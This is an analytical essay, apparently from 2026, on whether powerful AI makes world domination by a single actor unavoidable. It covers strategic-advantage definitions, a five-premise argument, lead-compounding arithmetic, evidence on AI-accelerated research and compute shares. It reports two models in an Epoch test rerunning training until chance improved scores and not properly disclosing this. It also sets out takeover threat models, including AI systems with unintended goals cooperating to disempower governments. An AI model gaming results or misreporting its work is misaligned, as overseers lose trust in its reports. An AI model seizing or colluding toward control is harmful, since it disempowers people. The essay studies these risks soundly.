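# Whether control of the world by a single actor can be avoided once AI is powerful

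## What total control means and why it might be hard to avoid

Several companies are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do nearly all the cognitive work people do. Many of the people building it expect superintelligence to follow, meaning AI far better than the best humans at nearly all of that work. Either would arrive in a world where roughly two hundred states and many companies share power, and none can impose its will on all the rest. No country earns more than a quarter of world income today, and no company earns as much as 1 per cent, according to *Extreme power concentration*, a problem profile by the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours.

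Some researchers argue that powerful AI will bring a period in which one actor (a state, a company, a person or an AI system) could dominate everyone else, and that no realistic policy can prevent this. Others expect power to stay divided because of rivals, deterrence, the spread of the technology or agreements.

The 80,000 Hours profile describes an invented scenario that begins in 2029, when an American company, Apex AI, builds a system that does AI research as well as human scientists can. Competitors, some of them Chinese, are months behind. The US government fears that China will overtake it, so it merges all American AI development into one classified project under a nine-seat council. Apex gets three of the seats and supplies the council's security systems, data analysis and AI advisers. By 2032 the council directs hundreds of millions of AI workers and controls most of the tax base.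 By 2035 the US economy has tripled while other nations have stagnated, and the executives of Apex and one other firm could seize the council and dictate terms to foreign governments. They never stage a coup, because their AI systems already tilt every major decision their way. It is hard to say in which year a coup became impossible to stop.

### Total control, decisive strategic advantage and singleton

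Total control is the ability of one actor to decide what happens in the world on every matter it cares about, with no one able to stop it. A moment of total control is a period, perhaps short, in which one actor could establish total control if it chose to. The executives in the story reach such a moment by 2035 at the latest. Both terms build on the sociologist Max Weber's idea of power, which Stead and Hobbs adapt in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*. By this definition, an actor has power to the extent that it can secure outcomes it favours, including when others resist. Total control is the extreme case, in which the actor can secure those outcomes even if everyone else resists together.

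People often confuse two older terms from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) introduced one of them, "decisive strategic advantage". *Superintelligence 7*, Katja Grace's (2014) reading-group guide to the book's fifth chapter, defines it as "a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination". EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that such an advantage is relative to what everyone else has, so a technology that would have let its owner dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough now. The same entry adds that domination may be much harder to achieve than destruction. A state with a large nuclear arsenal can threaten to ruin its rivals and still be unable to rule them, because it has no protection against retaliation.

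Bostrom's term is also stronger than the language used by most people who want their own side to win a race to AGI. *Counter considerations on AI arms races* compares it with the "robust military superiority" that Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, describes as one source of American leverage after AGI. A country could have that superiority and still face other countries it cannot control.

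*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its own existence and supremacy, and it has effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. Examples would include a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, and a friendly superintelligent machine that no one could thwart.

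In some of Bostrom's stranger examples of a singleton, nobody is in charge in the ordinary sense. He would count a world where all advanced cultures came to hold the same values, or one where a moral code whose followers favoured one another spread until joining was in everyone's interest. Every singleton he describes could solve global coordination problems, such as how to avoid an arms race. A government of the entire Earth would not count if independent space colonies lay within reach.

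A decisive strategic advantage is a position an actor holds, while a singleton is a way the world is arranged, so either can occur without the other. States could negotiate their way into a singleton without anyone being far ahead, and an actor with a decisive strategic advantage might not use it. A moment of total control lasts roughly as long as someone holds a decisive strategic advantage. If the holder uses that advantage, the result is a singleton with an identifiable actor at the top.

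### Four claims that people run together

The claim that powerful AI leads to domination by one actor may mean that someone will be able to take total control, that someone will take it, that whoever takes it will keep it, or that no policy could have prevented it. Each of these depends on a different kind of evidence.

Bostrom's fifth chapter, as Grace summarises it, asks whether a project will attain a decisive strategic advantage and, separately, whether it will use that advantage to form a singleton. The first question is mostly about technology and the second is about motives. The United States, for example, held back from conquering the world while it alone had nuclear weapons. Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover* relays part of Bostrom's explanation, which is that humans dislike staking everything they have on an even chance of doubling it. An AI system need not share that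 dislike. Bostrom concludes that a superintelligence with a decisive advantage would be more likely to use it than a human group would.

Bostrom thinks a singleton might be perpetually stable if surveillance and other security technologies let it stop challengers from emerging. 80,000 Hours adds that strikes would be ineffective once machines do all the work, a government run by AI could go on pursuing a dead ruler's aims, and a single world hegemon would have no foreign enemies. However, in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, a survey of expert opinion, Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025) doubt that a state that won an AI race would be internally stable. Whoever controls the AI could overthrow the government in a sudden coup, perhaps through a backdoor planted by an engineer. This possibility should worry the ruler, but it offers less comfort to everyone else because the coup's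 leader would take over the same total control.

Stead and Hobbs define extreme AI-driven power concentration as cases where AI lets a small group acquire power, the group uses it to disempower a majority of people, and the disempowerment becomes entrenched. Their definition excludes a moment of total control that passes without harm. Such a moment still matters here because entrenched disempowerment could begin with one.

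The claim about policy is separate from the others, because something that happens may still have been avoidable. 80,000 Hours concedes that if an enormous burst of progress gave one developer exclusive access to godlike capabilities, what followed would arguably be up to that developer alone. It also says that nearly everyone has an interest in preventing this, including most of the people who are powerful now, because they stand to lose out to whoever wins. Proof that someone will be able to take control would not show that efforts to prevent it must fail.

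### What "intrinsic" could mean

The claim that a moment of total control is intrinsic to powerful AI could mean that such a moment comes on every feasible path, that it comes by default, or only that it could come. A single feasible path on which power stays divided would refute the first version but not the second, which concerns only what happens if governments and companies carry on roughly as they are. Refuting the third would require showing that some step toward total control cannot happen, which is hard to do for a technology nobody has built.

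Whether the strongest reading is true depends partly on which paths count as feasible. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) proposes that countries build the means to stop dangerous AI development and then impose a worldwide halt. Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that regards extinction as the likely result of the current course. If such a halt is feasible, the world can avoid total control for as long as the halt holds. But the halt is meant to end once the field has justified confidence that work can resume without catastrophe, possibly after decades, and total control could then become hard to avoid again. A halt therefore refutes the strongest reading only if something done during it makes total control avoidable afterwards.

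### Hard cases

A company that could dominate the world might choose to give up that power. The world would still have passed through a moment of total control, because the company had a decisive strategic advantage, even though no singleton formed. What happens next depends largely on how the company gives up its power. If it publishes its models so that anyone with enough computing power can run them, its advantage shrinks as others catch up. If it gives them to one head of government, the moment of total control continues under a new holder, who may have fewer scruples about using it.

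A coalition of governments is harder to classify. Bostrom says a singleton could contain a great variety of independent agents with their own goals, as a liberal democracy does. A coalition that decides by vote and can enforce its decisions would therefore be one actor, and to a country outside it, its control would look as total as a dictator's. Unlike a dictator, though, no member could do as it liked. If a member can refuse a decision and the others can't force it to comply, the coalition is an alliance among several powers. This is probably the case where each member has its own copy of the AI and its own chips to run it on.

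A hegemon that still has to bargain does not have total control, however strong it is. The United States failed to impose its preferred form of government on Afghanistan and Iraq, and Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, points out that the reason was not a lack of military capacity. Power and control can also differ within countries. 80,000 Hours notes that no institution today makes all the important decisions, so a group that seized even the most powerful government in the world might still be far from total control. But total control means control over the matters an actor cares about, so the power it requires depends on the actor's aims. A state that wanted only to stop anyone else from building superintelligence could reach total control with far less power than one that wanted to remake every society on Earth. The failure in Afghanistan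 shows how hard it is to remake a society, but it is weak evidence about whether a state could achieve the narrower aim.

The remaining case is an AI system that obeys no one. It fits every definition, since none requires the actor to be human, but it can be hard to tell whether a group of AI systems counts as one actor. Grace observes that the copies of an AI could together outperform the rest of humanity and still not be a single strategic unit, because different parties would be giving them orders. She calls this the usual outcome for new technologies. Rival systems could also become one actor without anyone noticing. Planned Obsolescence's *Could a company overpower nations*, by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, describes a scenario in which the AI systems that run the American and Chinese militaries both turn out to have goals their makers never intended, and then cooperate to disempower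 both governments.

### The argument in five premises

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), a note from a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, argues that the first project to build AGI could become a de facto world government. Forethought describes the note as work in progress on a line of research it does not plan to continue, and the argument takes up only two paragraphs. Spelled out, it needs five premises:

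1. The first project to build AGI decides whom its AI obeys.
2. That AI then speeds up AI research sharply.
3. The leader keeps its lead.
4. The lead converts into economic or military dominance.
5. No one checks the project in time.

If all five hold, there is a point at which the project determines what happens next for the world.

Premise 1 assumes that alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue the aims its developers or users intend, is achievable. If so, someone has to write the document that sets out how the AI should behave, which developers call a constitution or a model specification. Forethought thinks the obvious arrangement is for the project's governing board to have the final say on what the document means where it is unclear, and on any changes to it. The board would then control the AI's behaviour and, through it, the behaviour of later systems the AI helps to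 build. In a private company, the final say might belong to the chief executive, who could outwit the board or, once AGI exists, ignore it.

Premise 2 concerns an intelligence explosion, which is rapid, self-reinforcing progress that begins when AI does most of the work of improving AI. Amadori and colleagues explain why some people expect one. Human researchers would no longer limit the pace, and if chips or electricity became the limit, AI might ease that too by speeding up the design and production of better chips.

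The case for premise 3 starts from how close the competitors are. According to Planned Obsolescence, the top few companies have been within a few months of each other for the last couple of years. A lead of a few months normally matters little, but in a fast feedback loop AI progresses much further in that time, so the same lead becomes a much larger gap in what the systems can do. Bostrom similarly argued in 2014 that a project that started just behind the leader might still be far inferior when the leader reached superintelligence.

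To support premise 4, Forethought lists things a project with superintelligence might quickly be able to do. It could automate more than 99 per cent of the economy, build its own army, disarm the other military powers without bloodshed, or outmanoeuvre them so that they did its bidding without a fight. It could also stop others from developing superintelligence, and claim the resources of space before anyone else. The list is speculative, as Forethought acknowledges. Forethought doesn't explain how a project would do any of these things, so premise 4 has the least support of the five within the note.

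Whether premise 5 holds depends on who runs the project. Forethought considers a company the easiest to restrain because its government begins with far more hard power, can monitor it, and can take it over by force. A government has no comparable authority above it, though other countries might still obtain a copy of the AI by threatening war or cutting off components needed to make chips. A consortium of governments would be harder still to restrain because it would have more hard power, could contain the entire chip supply chain, and would leave fewer potential adversaries outside. Forethought prefers a project run by several democracies and trusts it most with world government, but outsiders could do least to stop such a project.

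Forethought agrees that a decent project might give its power away, by publishing its models or handing them to political leaders, but answers that this would be the project's choice. That possibility doesn't undermine the conclusion, which is about what the project would be able to do. If everyone else's freedom depends on one board's good will, the board decides what happens to them, even when it decides generously.

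But the answer fails if the project binds itself early enough. Suppose that well before its AI became dangerous, the project had trained it to obey the law over the company, and outsiders had checked the training. The project could not then keep the power for itself and would have nothing to give back, so premise 1 would be false. The point about choice therefore applies only to promises that the project remains free to break.

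Forethought says the likelihood of the whole sequence depends on the speed, scale and concentration of the intelligence explosion. Speed is the rate at which capabilities improve. Scale is how long fast improvement goes on, and therefore how capable the final system is. Concentration is how far the project can proceed without relying on outsiders, who would have leverage over it if it needed their chips, factories or electricity. Forethought says that nobody knows how any of the three will turn out and that the evidence does not rule out high values for all of them. It also says that bottlenecks could slow progress and competitors catch up, AI systems could take over, or the world could coordinate a sensible response. This supports the claim that a moment of total control could come. It offers some support for the claim that one comes by default, at least if progress is very fast. It does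 not address the claim about every feasible path.

The argument holds only if all five premises are true. If each had a 70 per cent chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance that all five were true would be about 17 per cent. But the premises are not independent. Very fast progress makes it easier for the leader to stay ahead and turn the lead into dominance, and harder for anyone to react in time, so premises 3, 4 and 5 are more likely to be true if premise 2 is. This raises the probability by an amount no one knows how to estimate. The five premises also describe only one route to total control. A project in second place that overtook the leader would reach it by another route.

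### Which premise each group of critics rejects

Barnett and Scher reject premise 1 because they think loss of control is the default outcome if developers build superintelligence soon. If developers lost control, no board would decide whom the AI obeys.

Some people reject premise 2. They expect AI to progress more slowly and to take over many jobs without overturning the economic and geopolitical order. Amadori and colleagues call this view the replacement doctrine.

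Grace published her summary with a dissent by Paul Christiano, an AI researcher. He rejects premise 3, arguing that new technologies usually spread. He estimates that a team with a billion-dollar budget would have to become about 10,000 times as productive to outcompete the rest of the world.

Weisiger disputes premise 4, arguing that adversaries adapt to every military innovation, that nuclear weapons protect a great power's core interests, and that winning battles does not bring political control. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object on economic grounds. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan distinguishes inventing a method from turning it into products and from the spread of those products through society. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to the pair, quotes their view that adoption was slow and uncertain in past technological revolutions.

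Believers in deterrence reject premise 5 because they expect rival states to sabotage, or threaten to sabotage, any project that comes close to dominance. Barnett and Scher analyse this situation as "Threat of Sabotage".

These objections reflect different positions. According to Amadori and colleagues, people who expect extinction and people who expect one actor to dominate largely agree about how fast and how far AI will develop, but disagree about whether anyone will keep it under control. If those who expect extinction are right and only premise 1 fails, a single actor still gains total control, but that actor is the AI.

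## How a short lead in AI could become an overwhelming one

Premise 3, that the leader keeps its lead, depends on a lead of a few months mattering far more once AI does most AI research. Some arithmetic shows when it would matter that much.

Suppose two AI projects follow the same path, with one three months behind, so that whatever the leader can do today, the follower can do in three months. The gap in time stays the same, but the gap in capability is wider when both are progressing faster. Similarly, two cars that pass every lamp post three seconds apart are about 40 metres apart in town and 100 metres apart on a motorway.

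### Three months on different curves

Under exponential growth, capability multiplies by the same factor every year. If it doubles every year, a leader three months ahead is always about 1.2 times as capable as the follower. If it doubles every month, the same leader is always 8 times as capable. Faster growth makes the ratio larger, but the ratio stays constant as long as the growth rate does.

The percentage rate of improvement can also rise as the AI gets better. A simple model of this is dA/dt = A², where A is capability and t is time. The solution is A = 1/(T − t), where T is the date at which the formula gives infinity. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If time is measured in months, a follower three months behind has capability 1/(T − t + 3), so the ratio of leader to follower is (T − t + 3)/(T − t). This ratio rises from 1.25 a year before T to 13 about a week before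 T.

Capability can't become infinite, because chips, energy or physics would eventually stop its growth. Once the leader stops growing, the follower catches up. The table adds a ceiling on capability that the leader reaches a quarter of a month before T. One unit is the leader's capability a year before T.

| Time | Leader | Follower | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months before T | 1 | 0.8 | 1.25 |
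| 3 months before T | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 month before T | 12 | 3 | 4 |
| ¼ month before T: leader reaches the ceiling | 48 | 3.7 | 13 |
| 1 month after that | 48 | 5.3 | 9 |
| 2 months after | 48 | 9.6 | 5 |
| 3 months after | 48 | 48 | 1 |

So the leader gets a window, which matters only if it is long enough to act in. Its length depends on how big a gap domination requires. If twice the rival's capability were enough, the window in this example would last five and a half months. If it took ten times, the window would be 25 days. A higher ceiling would lengthen the ten-times window, but never to much more than three months, because the follower would still be only three months behind.

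All this assumes that neither project interferes with the other. If the leader used its three months to stop the follower, the ratio would never fall, and stopping one or two rivals is much easier than running the world. If the follower stole the leader's model when the ratio was at its peak, and had the chips to run it, the gap would close at once.

Anyone hoping to restrain the leader would have to act within the same window. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) points out that faster technology does not speed up the people and institutions that have to respond to it. If the events of the twentieth century had happened ten times as fast, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. The paper also gives the example of American drug regulators, who had to give at least 15 days' public notice of an advisory meeting on a Covid vaccine. That notice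 alone would take up a sixth of a three-month window. The leader's own board and engineers would be just as slow, but they would have better AI to advise them.

### What decides whether growth feeds on itself

The equation dA/dt = A² describes an extreme case in which AI does all the research and improvements never get harder to find. In practice they get harder, because researchers find the easy ones first. Whether growth still speeds itself up depends on the returns to research, r, which is the number of times AI software doubles in capability when the total research ever done on it doubles. Software here means algorithms and training methods, as opposed to chips.

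Once AI does the research, doubling the quality of the software doubles the research labour that the same chips can supply. If r is above 1, the extra labour more than makes up for the growing difficulty of further improvements, and each doubling comes sooner than the last. If r is exactly 1, growth is exponential. If r is below 1, growth slows and the ratio between leader and follower shrinks towards 1.

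How far r is above 1 also matters. Suppose AI took over all AI research today, while capability was growing at a rate that would double it in a year, and chips never ran short. With no diminishing returns, T would be about 17 months away. If r were 2, T would be nearly three years away, and if r were 1.2, almost nine years.

Forethought has tried to estimate r by comparing how fast AI software improves with how fast the number of human researchers working on it grows. It found that software probably improves faster, which puts r above 1. Forethought therefore thinks the first systems able to fully automate AI development could produce far more advanced ones within months, even with no new chips.

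The fixed supply of chips is also one of two major obstacles that Forethought examines. Researchers test their ideas by training models, so new ideas are of limited use if there is only enough computing power to test a few of them. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) uses a standard economic formula in which labour and computing power for experiments matter equally. Progress then rises with the square root of labour, so nine times the labour on the same chips gives three times the progress. If the chips stay fixed, this formula raises the break-even value of r from 1 to 2, so an estimate only a little above 1 would no longer imply an explosion. But better algorithms can also reduce the computing power each experiment needs, which lowers the break-even value again.

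Some evidence suggests that computing power is already scarce inside AI companies. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a September account of how the company's researchers use AI, reports that new security rules restricted work on its Astra model in August. The chips allocated to Astra experiments fell by 59 per cent in a week, and experiments on other models took up about 85 per cent of the freed capacity, which suggests that researchers had other experiments waiting.

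Tasks that AI cannot yet do also limit how much it can speed up research. If AI did nine-tenths of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, research would go only ten times as fast. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up a growing share of its researchers' effort and to become the important bottlenecks. In *Lossy self-improvement*, Lambert (2026) expects a year or more of rapid progress at the frontier, much of it from AI coding tools, but denies that self-improvement leads to a fast takeoff, meaning a sudden run to superintelligence.

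MacAskill and Moorhouse think the quantity of AI labour will outweigh such brakes. Human research effort worldwide grows by less than 5 per cent a year. By their early-2025 figures, the computing power used in the largest training runs was growing about 4.5-fold a year, better algorithms were cutting the computation needed for a given result by a factor of three each year, and improvements made after the main training run added roughly another factor of three. They estimate that AI's total cognitive labour is growing more than 500 times as fast as human research effort. Once there is as much AI labour as human labour, total research effort would therefore rise sharply, and they expect a century's worth of technological progress in under ten years. They allow that fields with slow or expensive experiments, such as drug development, would speed up less than mathematics or computer science.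 AI research falls between these, since its experiments run on computers but the computers cost billions.

### What AI contributed to AI research in 2026

OpenAI said in September that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August its agents (AI systems that work through a task by themselves) were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work in the research organisation. Before June they had worked less time than the humans.

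OpenAI's November follow-up under the same main title, *Research acceleration* (2026), reports that in October the agents completed, unaided, an estimated 46 per cent of the tasks researchers gave them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. Results varied widely by type of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 79 per cent of jobs that involved watching over a training run but failed at 75 per cent of complex coding tasks for inference, the software that runs a finished model for its users.

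These percentages cover only the tasks that researchers chose to hand over, so 46 per cent is not the share of AI research that AI can do. Researchers presumably keep back work they expect an agent to do badly. As the agents improve, researchers will give them harder tasks, which could hold the success rate down even while the agents take on more of the work. Longer tasks also need supervision. According to OpenAI's September account, people stepped in at least once in over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range. Very little of what the agents produced was high-level planning.

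Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, ran a harder test and got a much less impressive result (Owen and Bye, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, 2026). Epoch chose Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent training technique published by human researchers, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. It then gave two models that had never seen the paper on this technique 3,000 hours of chip time each, cut them off from the internet, and asked them for a new technique that would beat a strong existing baseline. To succeed, a model had to come up with an idea, implement it, analyse the results and try again.

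OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced a method that, on a generous reading, achieved 35 per cent of the human technique's gain. Epoch lowered this to 15 per cent after correcting for the method slowing down training, and even that gain seems to have come from copying older methods. The technique from Anthropic's Fable 5 brought no improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and neither properly disclosed this in its write-up, so a person would have to check everything they reported. Newer models whose training data probably included the paper did better but still fell short of its result. Owen and Bye infer that both coming up with ideas and carrying them out are bottlenecks.

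The test covered only one technique, and the comparison was demanding because Epoch chose a human project that had already worked. Many research projects by capable people fail. It might have been fairer to compare the AI with a typical human team given the same chips and the same brief, with no ideas supplied, but Epoch did not test this. Even so, the result is evidence against any claim that AI could already run the whole loop by itself.

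An intelligence explosion could begin well before that, if AI makes human researchers fast enough. The most direct evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR is a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and its staff spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic, drawing on internal data and about fifteen interviews. They concluded that Anthropic's models are probably improving about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the numbers. On an index that combines many benchmarks, the speed-up is 1.9 times, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps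 80 per cent of the current acceleration.

Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. That leaves outsiders with a noisy benchmark trend and the judgement of people who saw more of the evidence.

If the factor of two is right, a three-month lead now contains as much progress as a six-month lead used to. That is far from the top of the table above, and a rival could tolerate it. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thinks the factor matters much more for what it implies about labour. Capability comes from training compute as well as software, so software progress must have sped up by a factor of more than two, perhaps up to three. By the square-root rule, that requires four to nine times the labour. Ideas have also been getting harder to find as Anthropic uses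 up the easy ones faster, and Cotra's final guess is about ten times the labour. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve times.

Other evidence also suggests that researchers have sped up, but it is weaker. Anthropic says that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), another METR researcher, applied several economic models to the code figures and estimated under all of them that coding agents make researchers more than twice as fast, though some of Kwa's colleagues disagree.

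Cotra's calculation can support either side. A tenfold increase in labour is extraordinary, and the multiplier should keep rising if AI keeps improving. But if doubling the pace takes ten times the labour, then experiments and diminishing returns are already cancelling out most of the benefit, and doubling the pace again would take far more than twice the labour. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, stresses that METR saw no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would stop further acceleration (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement). Mowshowitz also notes that Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of the bottlenecks, which is the part outsiders most need to see.

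### A decisive lead without an explosion

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the team behind the scenario *AI 2027*, argued in 2019 that a project could gain a decisive strategic advantage without runaway growth. If one country in the industrial era had been 30 years ahead of all the others in technology, it could plausibly have conquered them. If AI made technology advance ten times as fast as it did then, 30 years of progress would take three years; at a hundred times, it would take about four months. Leads of that length are ordinary, and companies and armies often keep secrets for that long. So even a smooth, widely anticipated transition could put one project 30 years ahead of the world, measured at the old pace.

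This fits the exponential case above, in which the ratio stays constant but can be very large. The advantage would last as long as the lead and the fast growth did, so the leader would not have to act during a brief peak.

Paul Christiano replied that a company that hoards its inventions for a bid at domination would fall behind competitors who trade with one another. It would give up sales revenue that it could use to buy more chips and develop more technology. To outspend everyone else on computing power, a project would already have to account for a large share of the world's spending, and Christiano would call such a project a coalition of states. He accepted that a major power might pull ahead and win a war easily, and that this could happen over shorter periods as progress speeds up.

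Kokotajlo answered that rich parent companies and investors can fund a project through years of losses, as Google had done with its AI laboratory DeepMind. But he came to accept that this gets harder in a very fast-growing economy, where a backer who is wealthy this year may be poor compared with next year's backers. He then suggested that a government could fund a secret project by taxing the booming economy. Wei Dai, another participant, proposed an easier solution for companies, which is to sell the use of a technology without revealing how it works. Google does this with its search engine, and AI companies that keep their models on their own servers now do the same. This greatly weakens Christiano's objection, because the leader no longer has to choose between revenue and secrecy.

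Other objections concern the analogy with a country. A company 30 years ahead is still a single company and can't use anyone else's factories, mines or soldiers. One commenter pointed to the battleship era, when a superior new design brought little lasting advantage because every navy with big enough shipyards soon switched to it. By that reasoning, infrastructure matters more than secrets, and a lead in software would last only if rivals lacked the chips to copy it. Others debated the theft of code. A rival may need more than three or four months to learn to use stolen code as well as its makers do, unless AI speeds up the learning too.

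Kokotajlo said at the time that he was not especially confident. Since then, Wei Dai's suggestion has strengthened the argument more than the other replies have weakened it, at least for the claim that one project could hold a long technological lead. Whether such a lead would let a company or a state dominate depends on what else it owned.

### Whether the rest of the world would feel it in time

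Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI's effects on the economy and society to take decades, however quickly the models improve. In *AI as Normal Technology*, they distinguish several stages, from invention through products to adoption, each with its own speed limit. Electric motors did little for factory productivity for decades, until owners rebuilt their plants and reorganised the work around them. In medicine and other fields where mistakes can do serious harm, users have good reason to adopt AI slowly. Even if a laboratory doubled its models' capability every month, hospitals, ministries and armies might still take years to change what they do.

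A short lead in AI may end before the leader can do much with it. Suppose turning an AI lead into weapons and industry takes five years, and the follower is three months behind. The follower would have the same AI for nearly all of those five years.

Cotra answers that an AI company could skip most of the slow stages. It could use its systems for AI research and chip design, sell just enough to stay in business, and put off products such as a good personal assistant, which would be much easier to build afterwards. Outsiders would see slow adoption and wrongly conclude that AI was progressing slowly. The advance would then arrive all at once, controlled by a company whose power over governments Cotra has separately warned about.

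The 2026 figures suggest that adoption is fast inside the AI companies. At the start of the year, the median OpenAI researcher used coding agents only modestly. By mid-August, median use was more than $600 worth a day, and by the November report it was $2,400. The research laboratory changed this much in eight months, while Narayanan and Kapoor would expect a similar change in a hospital to take much longer. But a laboratory has unusually willing users, and its agents mostly write code, which people can test and undo.

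Narayanan told Cotra that if outsiders could see into AI companies and found AI systems rapidly taking on broad authority, such as leading teams, handling procurement and moving large sums, he would take it as very strong evidence against much of his view. OpenAI's account instead describes its staff still setting the priorities, judging which results to pursue, and deciding whether to scale up or deploy a system.

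Slow adoption protects the world better in some areas than in others. A new weapon needs factories, and a new form of government needs people to obey it, so putting either in place would probably take longer than a lead of a few months. An attack on computer networks needs neither factories nor obedience, so the case that a leader could use such a short lead is strongest where it can act through software alone.

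### How soon forecasters expect it

In an estimate that Mowshowitz quotes, Benjamin Todd extended the trend in Anthropic's internal data and found that AI would lead the company's research by mid-2027. The research would plausibly be close to fully automated by the end of that year. Cotra says that naively extrapolating the current acceleration implies superintelligence within a year. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher working under human supervision by March 2028.

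Runaway self-improvement still has sceptics. Naam (2026) argued against it in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* in September, before METR published its findings. The AI researcher Ege Erdil remained doubtful after they came out. In a debate hosted by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in late November, he gave about a 20 per cent chance of an intelligence explosion that yields AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median estimate for full automation was 2040.

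The forecasts with the earliest dates all extend a trend that is about a year old, and they depend on each gain in speed helping to produce the next. The longer forecasts are also doubtful, because recent progress has been faster than some careful predictions. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 this year, but METR's central estimate is about 2. Even Erdil's estimate gives a one-in-five chance that the explosion comes within about two years, while the leading companies may still be only months apart.

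## Who holds the computing power, and how fast rivals catch up

How far one project could pull ahead in an intelligence explosion depends partly on its compute, the computing power used to train and run AI. Compute comes mainly from specialised chips, which are easier to count than ideas or talent. Epoch AI has counted them in several ways, usually in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of a single H100, a chip from the American company Nvidia that became the industry standard in 2023. The unit compares peak speeds, so a chip with too little memory can look better than it is.

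### Shares by country

The United States had about 75 per cent of the world's GPU cluster performance in May 2025 and China had 15 per cent, according to Segal's *The AI Balance of Power*, an article for the Council on Foreign Relations. GPUs are the processors that do most AI work, and a cluster is a large group of them working together. The figures match those in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), whose dataset covered only 10 to 20 per cent of the world total.

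A newer method, which covers far more, uses customs records to trace chips leaving Taiwan, where almost every advanced AI chip is sent for packaging, the step that joins the processor to its memory. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses this method to put 72 per cent of the AI compute acquired since 2022 in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including the chips China makes itself. The American share of new compute rose to 78 per cent in the first half of 2026, according to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), which reports on the same research. China has about 18 per cent of the world's AI chips by number, but many are weaker models. The old and new figures measure different things, so the drop from 15 to 10 per cent doesn't show that China's share shrank, but the 78 per cent figure suggests that the American share is still growing.

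The largest AI data centre in operation is SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Its computers have a power capacity of 946 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's September 2026 ranking, *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*. One of China's largest, at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, has a capacity of 170 megawatts and computing power equivalent to 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. That is about 18 per cent of Colossus 2's power capacity but 7 per cent of its computing power, because Huawei's chips do much less work for the same electricity.

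### Shares by company

Compute is more evenly spread among companies. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of it at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, by Epoch AI's count. Google has the most, with around a quarter of everything sold since 2022, and about three quarters of that consists of chips it designed itself, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world’s compute?*

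The companies that own chips are often not the ones that build the best models with them. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five leading developers were using in December 2025, in millions of H100-equivalents:

| Developer | Median estimate | 90 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25 to 2.19 |
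| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01 to 2.55 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84 to 1.72 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61 to 1.64 |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55 to 0.70 |

Together, the five developers used about 6.1 million. Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (2026) puts the world total at 17.1 million, so they had a little over a third. Epoch AI also concludes that most AI compute probably does not go to frontier AI. A leading developer could therefore increase its compute several-fold by renting or buying chips now used for other work, even if no more were made. A government that merged all five projects would have three and a half times as much compute as OpenAI had.

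China as a whole seems to have had about 2 million H100-equivalents at the time, only slightly more than OpenAI. This follows from Epoch AI's median estimate that 660,000 had been smuggled in, roughly a third of the country's total. The estimate ranges from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

The United States has a dominant share of the world's compute, but no single company does. A company trying to get ahead of everyone else would face several American competitors of about its own size. If the US government took charge of all the compute on its soil, its nearest rival would have about a seventh as much. But the government owns little of that compute. Segal puts federal spending on non-defence AI research at about $3.3 billion in the 2025 fiscal year, while American private investment in AI exceeded $109 billion in 2024.

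### How quickly the shares can change

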